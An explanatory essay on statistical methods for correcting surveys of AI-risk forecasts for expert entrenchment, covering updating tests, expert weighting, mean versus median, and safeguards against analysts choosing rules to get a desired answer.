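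But people often come to believe in what they work on. If the 34 chemists using the second method persuaded themselves that its chance of success was 50%, while the other 66 still said 30%, the poll's average would be about 37%, seven points too high. Their enthusiasm would still help chemistry by keeping them at work on the method. The 66 might overrate their own method too, so any correction would have to apply to both groups.

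The 34 may also know things about the second method that nobody else has had reason to learn. A pollster would want to keep that knowledge while removing the effect of their enthusiasm, which is hard to do by giving their opinions less weight. If a funding body used the same weights to decide whose research to support, it could drive out the minority that Kitcher wanted to protect.

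## How could an aggregate be corrected for entrenchment?

To correct an aggregate (a combined estimate) for entrenchment, a pollster has to identify the experts who revise their estimates too little, then either adjust those estimates to match the evidence or give them less weight. Researchers have methods for each step, but they developed most of them for questions that resolve within months. Surveys of AI risk lack much of the data these methods need, and some of the methods would penalise the best forecasters.

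### Testing whether people revise enough

Judging whether an expert's revision was large enough normally requires knowing how strong the evidence was, and sceptics and worried experts disagree about that. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) present a test that avoids this problem because it needs only a person's successive probabilities. It works because people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

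Movement here means the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If people follow Bayes' rule, their movement will on average equal the reduction in their uncertainty, whatever evidence they see.

Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin lands tails and she drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

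An expert whose estimate goes from 50% to 70% to 90% has a movement of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, so her movement is only half of what would be expected. This suggests under-updating, because someone who responds too weakly to a run of strong evidence would show this pattern.

But it proves nothing about her. Suppose that at 70% she was waiting for a result with a two-thirds chance of raising her estimate to 90% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 30%. The two outcomes average 70%, as they should, and the expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.08. An observer who sees only the rise to 90% finds a movement of 0.04 and a reduction of 0.12. The observer learns nothing from the earlier step, because movement and reduction are always equal for a step that starts at 50%.

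Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series of estimates can prove that a person's beliefs moved too little. They imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, so an observer can go from 50% to certainty in tiny steps without error. An expert who lowers her estimate of an AI catastrophe a little after every safe year may be just as rational.

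The test therefore needs many series. In one simulation, forecasters gave each new signal only 85% of its proper weight, and the test detected this 13% of the time with ten series and 63% of the time with 100. When forecasters instead gave their earlier beliefs 20% too much weight, the test detected it 38% of the time with ten series and almost always with 100.

Augenblick and Rabin also recommend using the test only when total movement, summed across all series, is at least 3. Estimates of AI risk are too small and steady to meet that threshold. Someone who moves from 5% to 10% adds 0.0025 to the total, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such revisions. LEAP re-interviewed only 264 people in spring 2026.

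Careless answers are another problem, because random errors add movement without making anyone more certain. Each revision adds, on average, twice the variance of the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points, that is 0.005 per revision, twice what a real move from 5% to 10% adds. An entrenched panel could then appear to over-react.

The most stubborn experts are among the hardest for this test to detect. An expert who says 5% every year passes because both her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are zero. More generally, someone who ignores a piece of evidence passes because her record looks the same as that of someone who never saw it.

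*Martingale Score* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, uses another test that doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence was. The test checks whether starting estimates predict which way they are later revised. If people who start high tend to rise and people who start low tend to fall, they seem to be using new evidence to reinforce their existing views. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and treats either this pattern or too little movement as a sign of entrenchment.

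Both tests can mislead when everyone is responding to the same event. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a worried expert at 20% see evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. They correctly move to 2.9% and 43%. The movement test suggests over-reaction, because both moved closer to 50% and so became less certain. The other test suggests entrenchment, because the person who started higher rose by far more percentage points.

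These tests suit a wide range of short-term forecasts better than one repeated question about extinction, because news in one direction tends to balance news in the other over many unrelated questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied theirs to 3,408 volunteers forecasting 291 geopolitical events and found 20% too much movement. The short-term AI forecasts collected by LEAP and the XPT would be the best place to look for under-updating.

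The movement test doesn't work on surveys that ask only for a date, because a date doesn't show how uncertain the person is. The squared change in the date should, on average, equal the fall in its variance. If a researcher moves her estimate for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, the squared change is 14² = 196. If her standard deviation was 30 years, her variance was 900 and should typically fall to about 704, a standard deviation of about 27 years. Using the test would require asking the same people for a range each time, and Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 researchers between 2016 and 2019.

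### Extending a revision that fell short

If people do revise too little, a pollster could extend each revision in the direction the person has already moved. The natural scale for this is log-odds. Suppose people move only a fraction *f* of the way they should. Then

corrected log-odds = first log-odds + (second log-odds − first log-odds) / *f*

An expert who raises her estimate from 2% to 4% multiplies her odds by about 2.04. If that is half the revision the evidence justified, she should have multiplied them by 2.04 twice, which gives 7.8%. An expert who lowers his estimate from 20% to 10% multiplies his odds by 0.44, and under the same assumption he should have done so twice, which gives 4.7%.

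| Share of the proper revision people make (*f*) | Corrected estimate after a move from 2% to 4% | Corrected estimate after a move from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 1.0% |

The answer depends heavily on *f*, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. The method also assumes that each person moved in the right direction. At 50%, the expert who said 4% ends up above the one who said 10%. If they were responding to the same news, one of them probably misread it, and the correction magnifies that mistake.

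Extending people's revisions also magnifies careless answers. If someone says 5% one year and 10% the next only because they rounded differently, treating that change as half of the update they should have made turns the 10% into 19%. But someone who refuses to move keeps the same estimate, because there is no revision to extend.

Estimating *f* requires a benchmark for the evidence. McDiarmid had one for his psychologists because each replication produced a number with a known margin of error, which new arguments about AI risk don't have. Treating his average figures as one person's answers implies an *f* of about 42% when the evidence pointed down and 23% when it pointed up.

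A possible substitute is how far other people revised their forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses shifts in human crowds' combined forecasts to judge how far language models should revise theirs. A pollster could similarly compare each AI expert with the rest of a panel. This would identify people who revise less than their colleagues, but it would miss a failure shared by the whole panel. It also assumes that the panel's average is a good guide, whereas Bordalo and colleagues found that economists' average forecast moved too little.

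*f* is also unlikely to be the same for all evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. On average, they acted as if a signal of strength *S* had strength 0.88 × *S*^0.76, where *S* is the logarithm of the number by which the signal should multiply the odds. The table applies this formula to three strengths of evidence.

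| Evidence should multiply the odds by | People multiply them by about | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 132% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 72% |

The same economists found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and most news revealed little about it, and too little shortly before the outcome. Forecasts of AI risk for 2100 concern a distant outcome. If AI experts behave like these traders, they over-react to most news about long-run risk, and moving their estimates further in the direction of their revisions would make those estimates worse.

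Even when forecasters under-react, making their revisions larger may improve accuracy little. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Small steps to accuracy*, using forecasts from 515 volunteers who had answered questions from a pool of 481 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Making every revision 20–30% larger improved the accuracy of their final forecasts by only 0.3%. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

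However, the volunteers' forecasts moved too much on average by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. Perhaps many first guesses were poor. Correcting a poor guess adds movement, and a larger revision would have moved the forecast even further from that guess. Whatever the reason, a pollster would shrink the revisions if relying on this measure but enlarge them if relying on the other.

### Shared errors

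Entrenched experts may share an error because they learned from the same people or have defended the same position together. Averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The earlier formula for a group's effective number of independent opinions shows why. Suppose *n* people's errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

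[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent people would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty people therefore count as 6.9 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1 and as 1.9 if it is 0.5. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that *m* can't exceed 1/*r*, so recruiting more people soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million people would count as fewer than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones.

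If every pair of experts is equally correlated, this gives no reason to change anybody's weight. It only means that their average is less reliable than it looks. Weights should change when some experts are more closely connected than others. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, gives the general rule for making the combined error as small as possible when forecasts are unbiased:

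**w** = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

Here Σ is a grid of the experts' error variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones. With two groups whose errors are independent of each other, the rule becomes much simpler. If the groups count as *m*₁ and *m*₂ independent people, giving the first group's average a weight of *w* produces a variance of

*w*²σ²/*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)²σ²/*m*₂

This is smallest when *w* = *m*₁ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂), so each group should count in proportion to its effective number. In a poll of 20 closely connected experts, with a correlation of 0.5, and five unconnected outsiders, a plain mean gives the connected group 80% of the weight. The rule gives it 1.9 / 6.9, or about 28%. The rule applies whether the connected group is worried or sceptical.

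The correlation between people's errors, *r*, is hard to estimate because the spread of answers within a group gives only σ²(1 − *r*). Members of a group could give similar answers because they share a large error or because they are all close to the truth. To tell which, a pollster needs the same people's errors on many resolved questions. The XPT and LEAP can supply some of these, but people who make similar mistakes about next year's AI systems may not make similar mistakes about extinction.

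Lowering an expert's weight also discards some of what that expert knows. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies both to information the forecaster shares with others and to information nobody else has. Suppose three experts start with a probability of 1%. All three know a fact that multiplies the odds by four, and each knows a different private fact that doubles them, so each says 7.5%. Someone who knew all four facts would say 24%, but every weighted average of the three answers is 7.5%.

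*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) allows the weights to sum to more than 1. For well-calibrated experts, each weight ranges from 1 when they are independent to 1/*n* when they repeat one another, so the total equals the effective number of independent experts. A pollster who applies these weights to the three experts' shifts in log-odds gets exactly 24% when the correlation is 0.4.

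Correcting for entrenchment requires knowing where the experts started as well as how correlated they are. Suppose 20 experts all say 5% and have a correlation of 0.5. If they began at 1%, the evidence raised their estimates, and combining it gives 19%. If they began at 50%, the evidence lowered them, and combining it gives 0.4%. AI surveys don't usually ask people what they would have believed before seeing any evidence, and many would find it hard to say.

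### Weights from track records

A pollster could instead base weights on accuracy, without needing to know whether a poor forecaster is entrenched. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. They get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and if the ranges are narrow.

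Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its ranges were somewhat less reliable but considerably narrower.

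To check whether some experts had scored well by luck, the researchers shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels would have shown differences of about the same size. The real differences were too large for luck to explain. Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so neither would be a good substitute for test questions.

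Asking experts for ranges can help even when their answers are weighted equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of their median estimates was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Combining the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave a number close to 200. Across all the studies, this method made the typical error much smaller, and weighting experts by performance reduced it further.

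The distribution of guesses helps explain this. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' single best guesses are occasionally so far off that their average may never stabilize, however many experts contribute. AI surveys that ask for quantities or dates could avoid some of this problem by collecting ranges.

Another approach measures how much each person adds to the group's accuracy. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, compare the group's scores on past questions with and without that person. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 − 100(*o* − *m*)², where *m* is the group's mean forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person's contribution is the group's average score with them minus its average score without them.

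Suppose three people assign probabilities of 60%, 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their mean is 70%, which scores 91. Without the third person, the mean is 60% and the score falls to 84, so that person contributed 7 points. Removing one of the others instead raises the mean to 75% and the score to 93.75, so each of them contributed −2.75. The method ignores anyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest by how much they contributed.

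Contribution weighting gives people more weight for being right when most of the group is wrong, and little for repeating the consensus. It therefore addresses part of the problem of shared errors without an estimate of *r*. Budescu and Chen tested it on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. Contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the plain mean's score and a perfect score. Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than the plain mean, perhaps because nearly everyone scores well on easy questions and badly on surprising ones.

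The volunteers' contributions had little to do with their education, their forecasting experience or how knowledgeable they considered themselves. When the researchers predicted 90 further events, updating the weights as each one resolved, the weighted forecast beat the plain mean on 71 of them. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical tournament. But *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that estimated weights often do worse than equal ones.

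Skill on one subject may not carry over to another. Budescu and Chen also studied professional forecasters of European inflation and economic growth, and found that 41% improved the group's forecasts of one but not the other, although both are standard subjects for economists. AI benchmarks and human extinction are much less alike than inflation and growth.

Either kind of weight could be calculated from the resolved questions in the XPT and LEAP. ESPAI was not designed to test its participants in this way. Adding ten questions with known answers to it would be easy, although participants could look up the answers or ask a chatbot. Questions about unpublished experimental results would be harder to cheat on.

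### Weights from how people revise

When forecasters have no track record, how they revise their forecasts might indicate how accurate they are. The simplest rule gives recent forecasts more weight. For example, a pollster could halve a forecast's weight for every six months of its age, so that a year-old forecast counts a quarter as much as a new one. This makes sense when important news has arrived since the older forecasts were made.

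However, Budescu and Chen found almost no relationship between how close to an event people submitted their forecasts and how much they contributed to the crowd's accuracy. Recency also can't identify entrenchment, because someone who repeats a ten-year-old opinion today has a forecast dated today. Everyone who takes a survey such as ESPAI answers at about the same time, so weighting by date would matter mainly when combining different surveys.

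How people revise is more informative. Atanasov and colleagues studied a tournament in which forecasters could update whenever they liked until a question resolved, typically after about three months. The researchers grouped forecasters by how often they updated and by the average size of their updates on one set of questions, then used Brier scores to measure their accuracy on another set. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of those used earlier, and lower is still better.

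| Typical updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

People who made small, frequent updates were both better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Those who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they seem to have had less to correct. Those who updated often began no better than others but improved, apparently because they followed the news. People who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate.

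An experiment within the tournament suggests that good habits can be taught. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on starting from historical base rates and combining several sources. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones, and their updates were 12% smaller. The training didn't include advice to make small updates, though, and simply shrinking everyone's updates would have made the forecasts worse.

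Among these forecasters, a small revision was more often a sign of a good first estimate than of entrenchment. An aggregate that extended small revisions, or gave less weight to the people who made them, would therefore have penalised the best forecasters. Repeatedly returning to a question and giving the same answer was a better sign of entrenchment, but still a weak one.

Giving more weight to people who make small updates would be unfair in a debate about extinction. Evidence that triples the odds would raise the estimate of a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% by only 0.2 percentage points, but it would raise a worried expert's estimate of 20% by 23 points. The rule would reward the sceptic for starting near zero. Measuring updates in log-odds would treat the two equally, but then a sceptic who carelessly wrote 0.1% one year and 0.3% the next would seem to have made a large update.

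AI surveys also can't show who updates frequently, because respondents can't choose when to answer. LEAP surveys its panel monthly, but it didn't repeat its question about AI's effect on society for about nine months. LEAP could let panellists revise any earlier forecast at any time, and it could record when they did. Only such a record would be comparable with the tournament's, because the tournament's forecasters chose when to update.

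### Asking better questions

Anonymous surveys should help if experts have changed their minds but don't want to say so in public. AI surveys generally report group results without naming respondents, so they already offer some protection. But comparing those results with public statements can't show how much difference anonymity makes, because experts who speak publicly differ in other ways from those who don't.

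A survey could measure how publicity affects what people report by randomly telling half its participants that it would publish their names beside their answers, then comparing the two halves. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the survey would need about 340 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a shift from 5% to 7.5%. Detecting a shift from 5% to 6% would take about 1,700 in each half, or 3,400 in total, which is more than ESPAI's 2,778 participants. Some people would also refuse to take part under their own names, which would distort the comparison.

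Anonymity can't remove people's wish to be consistent with themselves. Re-interviewing people can help measure this wish if the survey shows only half of them their earlier answers. If that half revised their answers less than the others did, the reminder would be discouraging them from changing their minds, though it might also help them avoid accidental changes.

To tell real revisions from random ones, pollsters should ask a few people the same question again after a week in which nothing important happened. Any changes would show how much answers vary by chance, and pollsters could subtract that from the movement seen over a year. The 2016 and 2019 surveys of AI researchers were three years apart, which is too long for this purpose. LEAP already has a panel it could ask.

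The most useful addition would be to have experts state in advance what would change their minds and by how much. Their answers would supply the benchmark that the log-odds correction lacks. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 5% and says she would raise it to 15% if a particular event happened by 2028 and lower it to 4% if it did not. For these answers to be consistent, she must give the event about a 9% chance.

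If the event happens and she then says 8%, she has moved about 42% as far in log-odds as she said she would. The pollster can ask why. She may have learned something else reassuring, or decided the event matters less than she had thought. If she has no such reason, the pollster can use her earlier 15% without guessing how much she under-updates in general. The 42% may not apply to her other revisions, since people respond differently to weak and strong evidence.

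The event should have a reasonable chance of happening, or most participants will never be tested. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project gave their event only a 1% chance. LEAP's question about catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress is better suited, because by 2030 one of those descriptions may match actual progress well enough to check what the same people say then. This will work only if LEAP keeps each person's answers linked and asks them again.

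## How much would a correction change the estimate, and could it make it worse?

Giving some experts less weight changes an average only if their answers differ from everyone else's. AI researchers' answers differ so little by career stage that halving the weight of senior researchers would barely change the result. Choosing the median instead of the mean would change the result far more. Even a small correction could still make the estimate worse if it discards knowledge or lets an analyst pick the answer.

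### How far a discount can move the mean

If *w* is an expert's weight and *p* is the expert's answer, the weighted mean is the average of *wp* divided by the average of *w*. The covariance of weight and opinion measures whether people with larger weights tend to give higher answers:

cov(*w*, *p*) = average of *wp* − (average of *w*) × (average of *p*)

Dividing both sides by the average weight turns the right-hand side into the weighted mean minus the plain mean, so

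weighted mean − plain mean = cov(*w*, *p*) / average of *w*

Suppose two equally large groups put the risk at 5% and 15%, so the mean is 10%. An analyst then cuts the second group's weight from 1 to 0.5. The average weight is now 0.75, and the average of *wp* is (5 + 7.5) / 2 = 6.25. The covariance is 6.25 − 0.75 × 10 = −1.25. Dividing it by 0.75 gives −1.67, so the estimate falls from 10% to 8.3%.

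If the covariance between weight and opinion is zero, even a severe discount doesn't change the estimate. Weighting by career stage comes close to this. In the figures Grace and colleagues published for the 2023 ESPAI, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with five or more years in their field made up half of the participants, halving their weight would raise that share only to 58.9%.

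The published results don't compare researchers who have taken a public position with those who haven't, so we don't know how much giving less weight to the first group would change the estimate. The change would probably be small, because few researchers are public figures. If a tenth of a panel had spoken out and their answers averaged ten points above everyone else's, halving their weight would lower the mean by about half a point.

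### The mean and the median

Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 answers to one of the ESPAI's extinction questions had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Choosing between the median and the mean changes the estimate more than any plausible discount would.

Since the published median was 5%, the lower half of the answers must have averaged between 0% and 5%. The upper half must then have averaged between 27.4% and 32.4% to produce the mean of 16.2%. An analyst determined to change the estimate could lower it by halving the weight of everyone in the upper half, or raise it by halving the weight of everyone in the lower half.

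| How the analyst combines the answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% |
| Mean, halving the weight of the upper half | 10.8% to 12.5% |
| Mean, halving the weight of the lower half | 19.9% to 21.6% |

Any rule that halves the weight of half the panel must give a mean between 10.8% and 21.6%. Even the most biased such rule leaves the mean at more than twice the median. A rule based on career stage would keep the mean close to the unweighted 16.2%.

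The mean is so much higher because a minority of people gave very high answers. It is also less stable. On the ESPAI's broader question about extremely bad outcomes, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

The median and the mean have different uses. Suppose nine experts say 1% and one says 91%. The median, 1%, describes what a typical expert thinks. But someone who considers each of the ten equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, 10%, because it includes the one-in-ten chance that 91% is right. Bengio's argument for averaging over plausible values supports the mean for this reason. The median is safer if many of the extreme answers are careless or come from people who misread the question.

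Another option is to average in log-odds, which gives 8.8% for groups at 5% and 15% without discounting either. That is most of the way from the simple average of 10% to the 8.3% produced by halving one group's weight. The type of average is probably a more important decision than the weights, though an analyst may choose it out of habit.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists and statisticians have spent decades trying to improve on the plain average of several forecasts. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that the plain average had performed best or almost best in many studies. In one competition with 1,001 economic series, it beat the other combination method the organisers tried. Economists call the plain average's success the **forecast combination puzzle**, because weights based on accuracy ought to do better.

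Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the frequent success of simple averages over estimated optimal weights to errors in estimating the weights. Suppose forecasters A and B make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight for A is 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so perfect weights would reduce the variance by only 4%.

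In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights from past errors. A weight that differs from the best one by *e* adds 2.5*e*² to the variance. Equal weights are off by 0.1, so estimated weights do better on average only if they are typically off by less than that. If errors follow a bell curve, getting that close takes about 23 past forecasts from each person. If B's variance were 1.2 instead of 1.5, it would take about 120. The closer the two forecasters' variances are, the less weighting can improve the estimate and the more data it requires.

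Weights that suited the past can also stop working when conditions change. *Forecast combinations* and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) both review explanations of the puzzle, and the second includes changing conditions as one of them. This is a particular worry for AI, because a forecaster who did well before ChatGPT may have been relying on trends that have since ended.

Correlations between forecasters are especially hard to estimate. Clemen describes a large comparison in which weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and Smith and Wallis also support ignoring the correlations. This counts against applying the full formula for shared errors to a panel of AI experts, although one can still count an obviously close-knit group as fewer independent opinions.

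Weighting forecasts can make the combined estimate more accurate than a plain average. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the plain average. Cooke's performance weights and Budescu and Chen's contribution weights usually beat it too. But all of these methods use forecasters' past accuracy, which a discount for age or publicity doesn't use.

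A fixed discount avoids estimating weights, but it can still be the wrong size. With two equally large groups, halving one group's weight reduces its share of the total from a half to a third. If neither group's average is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the discount helps only when the discounted group's error variance is more than 1.4 times the other's. If both groups are equally accurate, the discount increases the variance of the combined estimate by 11%. The studies of seniority give no reason to expect senior experts to be that much less accurate.

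A discount does more damage when it falls on the people whose answers are closest to the truth. In the example with groups at 5% and 15%, suppose the evidence warrants 12%. The plain mean of 10% is two points too low, and halving the second group's weight makes it almost four points too low.

### Choosing the rule to get the answer

An analyst who wants a particular result can choose a definition of seniority that produces it. Grace and colleagues used nine definitions, and discounting the senior group would lower the share of worried researchers under four of them and raise it under the other five. An analyst could say they were correcting for seniority whether they lowered the figure by discounting people with at least 100 citations or raised it by discounting people with 20 years in the field.

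The definition of "committed" is even easier to manipulate. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An analyst who counted signatures as public commitments would discount Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, who has dismissed the danger in interviews. The analyst would also have to decide whether Jordan's 2019 articles committed him to any view about extinction.

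Even an honest analyst who discounts senior experts may in effect be discounting something else, such as where they work. Suppose there are 100 experts, half of them senior. Forty of the senior experts work at universities and ten at AI companies, while ten of the junior experts work at universities and forty at AI companies. Everyone at a university puts the risk at 5% and everyone at a company puts it at 15%, regardless of seniority. The average is 10%. Halving the senior experts' weight raises it to 11%, because the companies' share of the total weight rises from 50% to 60%.

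Age made no difference to anyone's answer in this example, yet the discount changed the estimate. The new estimate could be better or worse, depending on why company staff say 15%. They might know about unreleased models, or their employers might reward that answer. The effect of research field could be mistaken for an effect of age in the same way if senior people worked mostly on older methods and junior people on language models.

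An analyst can avoid this by applying the discount within each type of employer and keeping each type's total weight fixed. The estimate in the example would stay at 10%. But each additional trait divides the sample further. Four two-level traits would split the 208 people in the ESPAI's comparison of timelines by time in field into 16 groups averaging 13 people.

### How experts might respond

Experts might keep their views private if they knew that a survey discounted public commitment, since that would be the easiest way to avoid the discount. Posting his warning would leave Coxon with less influence on the survey than a colleague who held the same opinion but kept quiet. If experts did keep quiet, the public would hear fewer arguments.

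Giving extra weight to changes of mind would encourage people to fake them. If a pollster doubled every revision in log-odds to correct for under-updating, anyone who wanted to be counted at 19% could say 5% one year and 10% the next without changing their mind.

Experts who expect their answers to be given less weight could also exaggerate them. If the rest of a large panel averages 5% and an expert believes 15%, she could make up for a halved weight by saying about 25%. This works only if the panel's estimate is a mean. The median would be the same whether she said 15% or 90%, because both answers are above the middle.

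ESPAI's headline figures count everyone equally, so its participants have had no reason to try these tactics. The risk would depend on how many experts cared about the result and how easily they could work out the weighting rule.

### Safeguards

Fixing the rule before anyone sees the answers prevents this kind of search only if the rule also specifies the size of the discount and whether to use the mean or the median. Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, so this is already normal practice in the field. Survey organisers could also give the rule to a third party and publish it only after the survey closes. This would bind the analyst without showing experts how to make their answers count for more, but it would stop working once experts expected the same rule in the next survey.

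Reporting the estimate with and without the discount lets readers see how much the discount matters. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents its main results with and without a different kind of weight, which counts researchers more if they are of a type that rarely answers surveys, based on traits such as field, citations and academic age. In the ESPAI, a similar method would give more weight to highly cited researchers, because they respond less often. A discount for seniority would do the opposite, so applying both might leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

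If the organisers publish two figures, partisans can quote whichever they prefer, so the organisers should state in advance which one is the main result. The rule for what counts as a public commitment must also apply to everyone, so that signing an open letter warning of extinction and ridiculing the idea in an interview both count.

### A test on resolved forecasts

Whether a discount helps is something researchers could test on the resolved questions from the XPT and LEAP. They would need to:

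1. Choose one measure of career stage and one of public commitment, and ask people who haven't seen the forecasts to classify each expert. Only statements made before the forecast count.
2. Register one discount for each trait, such as halving the weight of the more senior half of the panel.
3. Calculate the weighted and unweighted mean forecast for every question, and compare their Brier scores.
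4. Treat questions that depend on the same development, such as the XPT's questions about AI benchmarks, as one result.
5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with the labels "senior" and "committed" shuffled at random among the experts, to see how often luck does as well.

The test should run separately within each employer type and field where the sample is large enough. It also has to avoid rewarding a rule that scores well by luck. Any rule that happened to favour people who expect rapid change would have done well on the XPT's AI questions but badly on its climate questions. A discount that really removes entrenchment should improve accuracy on both.

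Testing whether a correction improves the estimate would take many questions. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that variability in the underlying forecasts can easily hide large differences caused by the weights. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, junior experts say 70% and senior experts say 60%. Halving the senior experts' weight moves the combined forecast from 65% to 66.7%, which improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0014. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 950 independent questions. If the senior experts said 40% instead, about 105 would be enough. On their own, the XPT's 38 resolved questions could reveal only very large differences.

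Researchers could reasonably adopt the discount if it improved the Brier score by at least 2% on new questions and beat at least 95% of the random shuffles, in both the XPT and LEAP. The improvement should also appear separately among experts who are worried about AI and experts who aren't. If the results ruled out an improvement that large, researchers could drop the idea. If the results were inconclusive, equal weights should remain the default, since they require no assumption about who is entrenched.

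Passing this test would justify the discount for forecasts a few years ahead. Applying it to extinction forecasts would also require assuming that people who are unreliable about the near term are unreliable about extinction. Researchers could check part of that assumption as later XPT questions resolve, by seeing whether the discount's advantage grows or disappears for longer-range forecasts.
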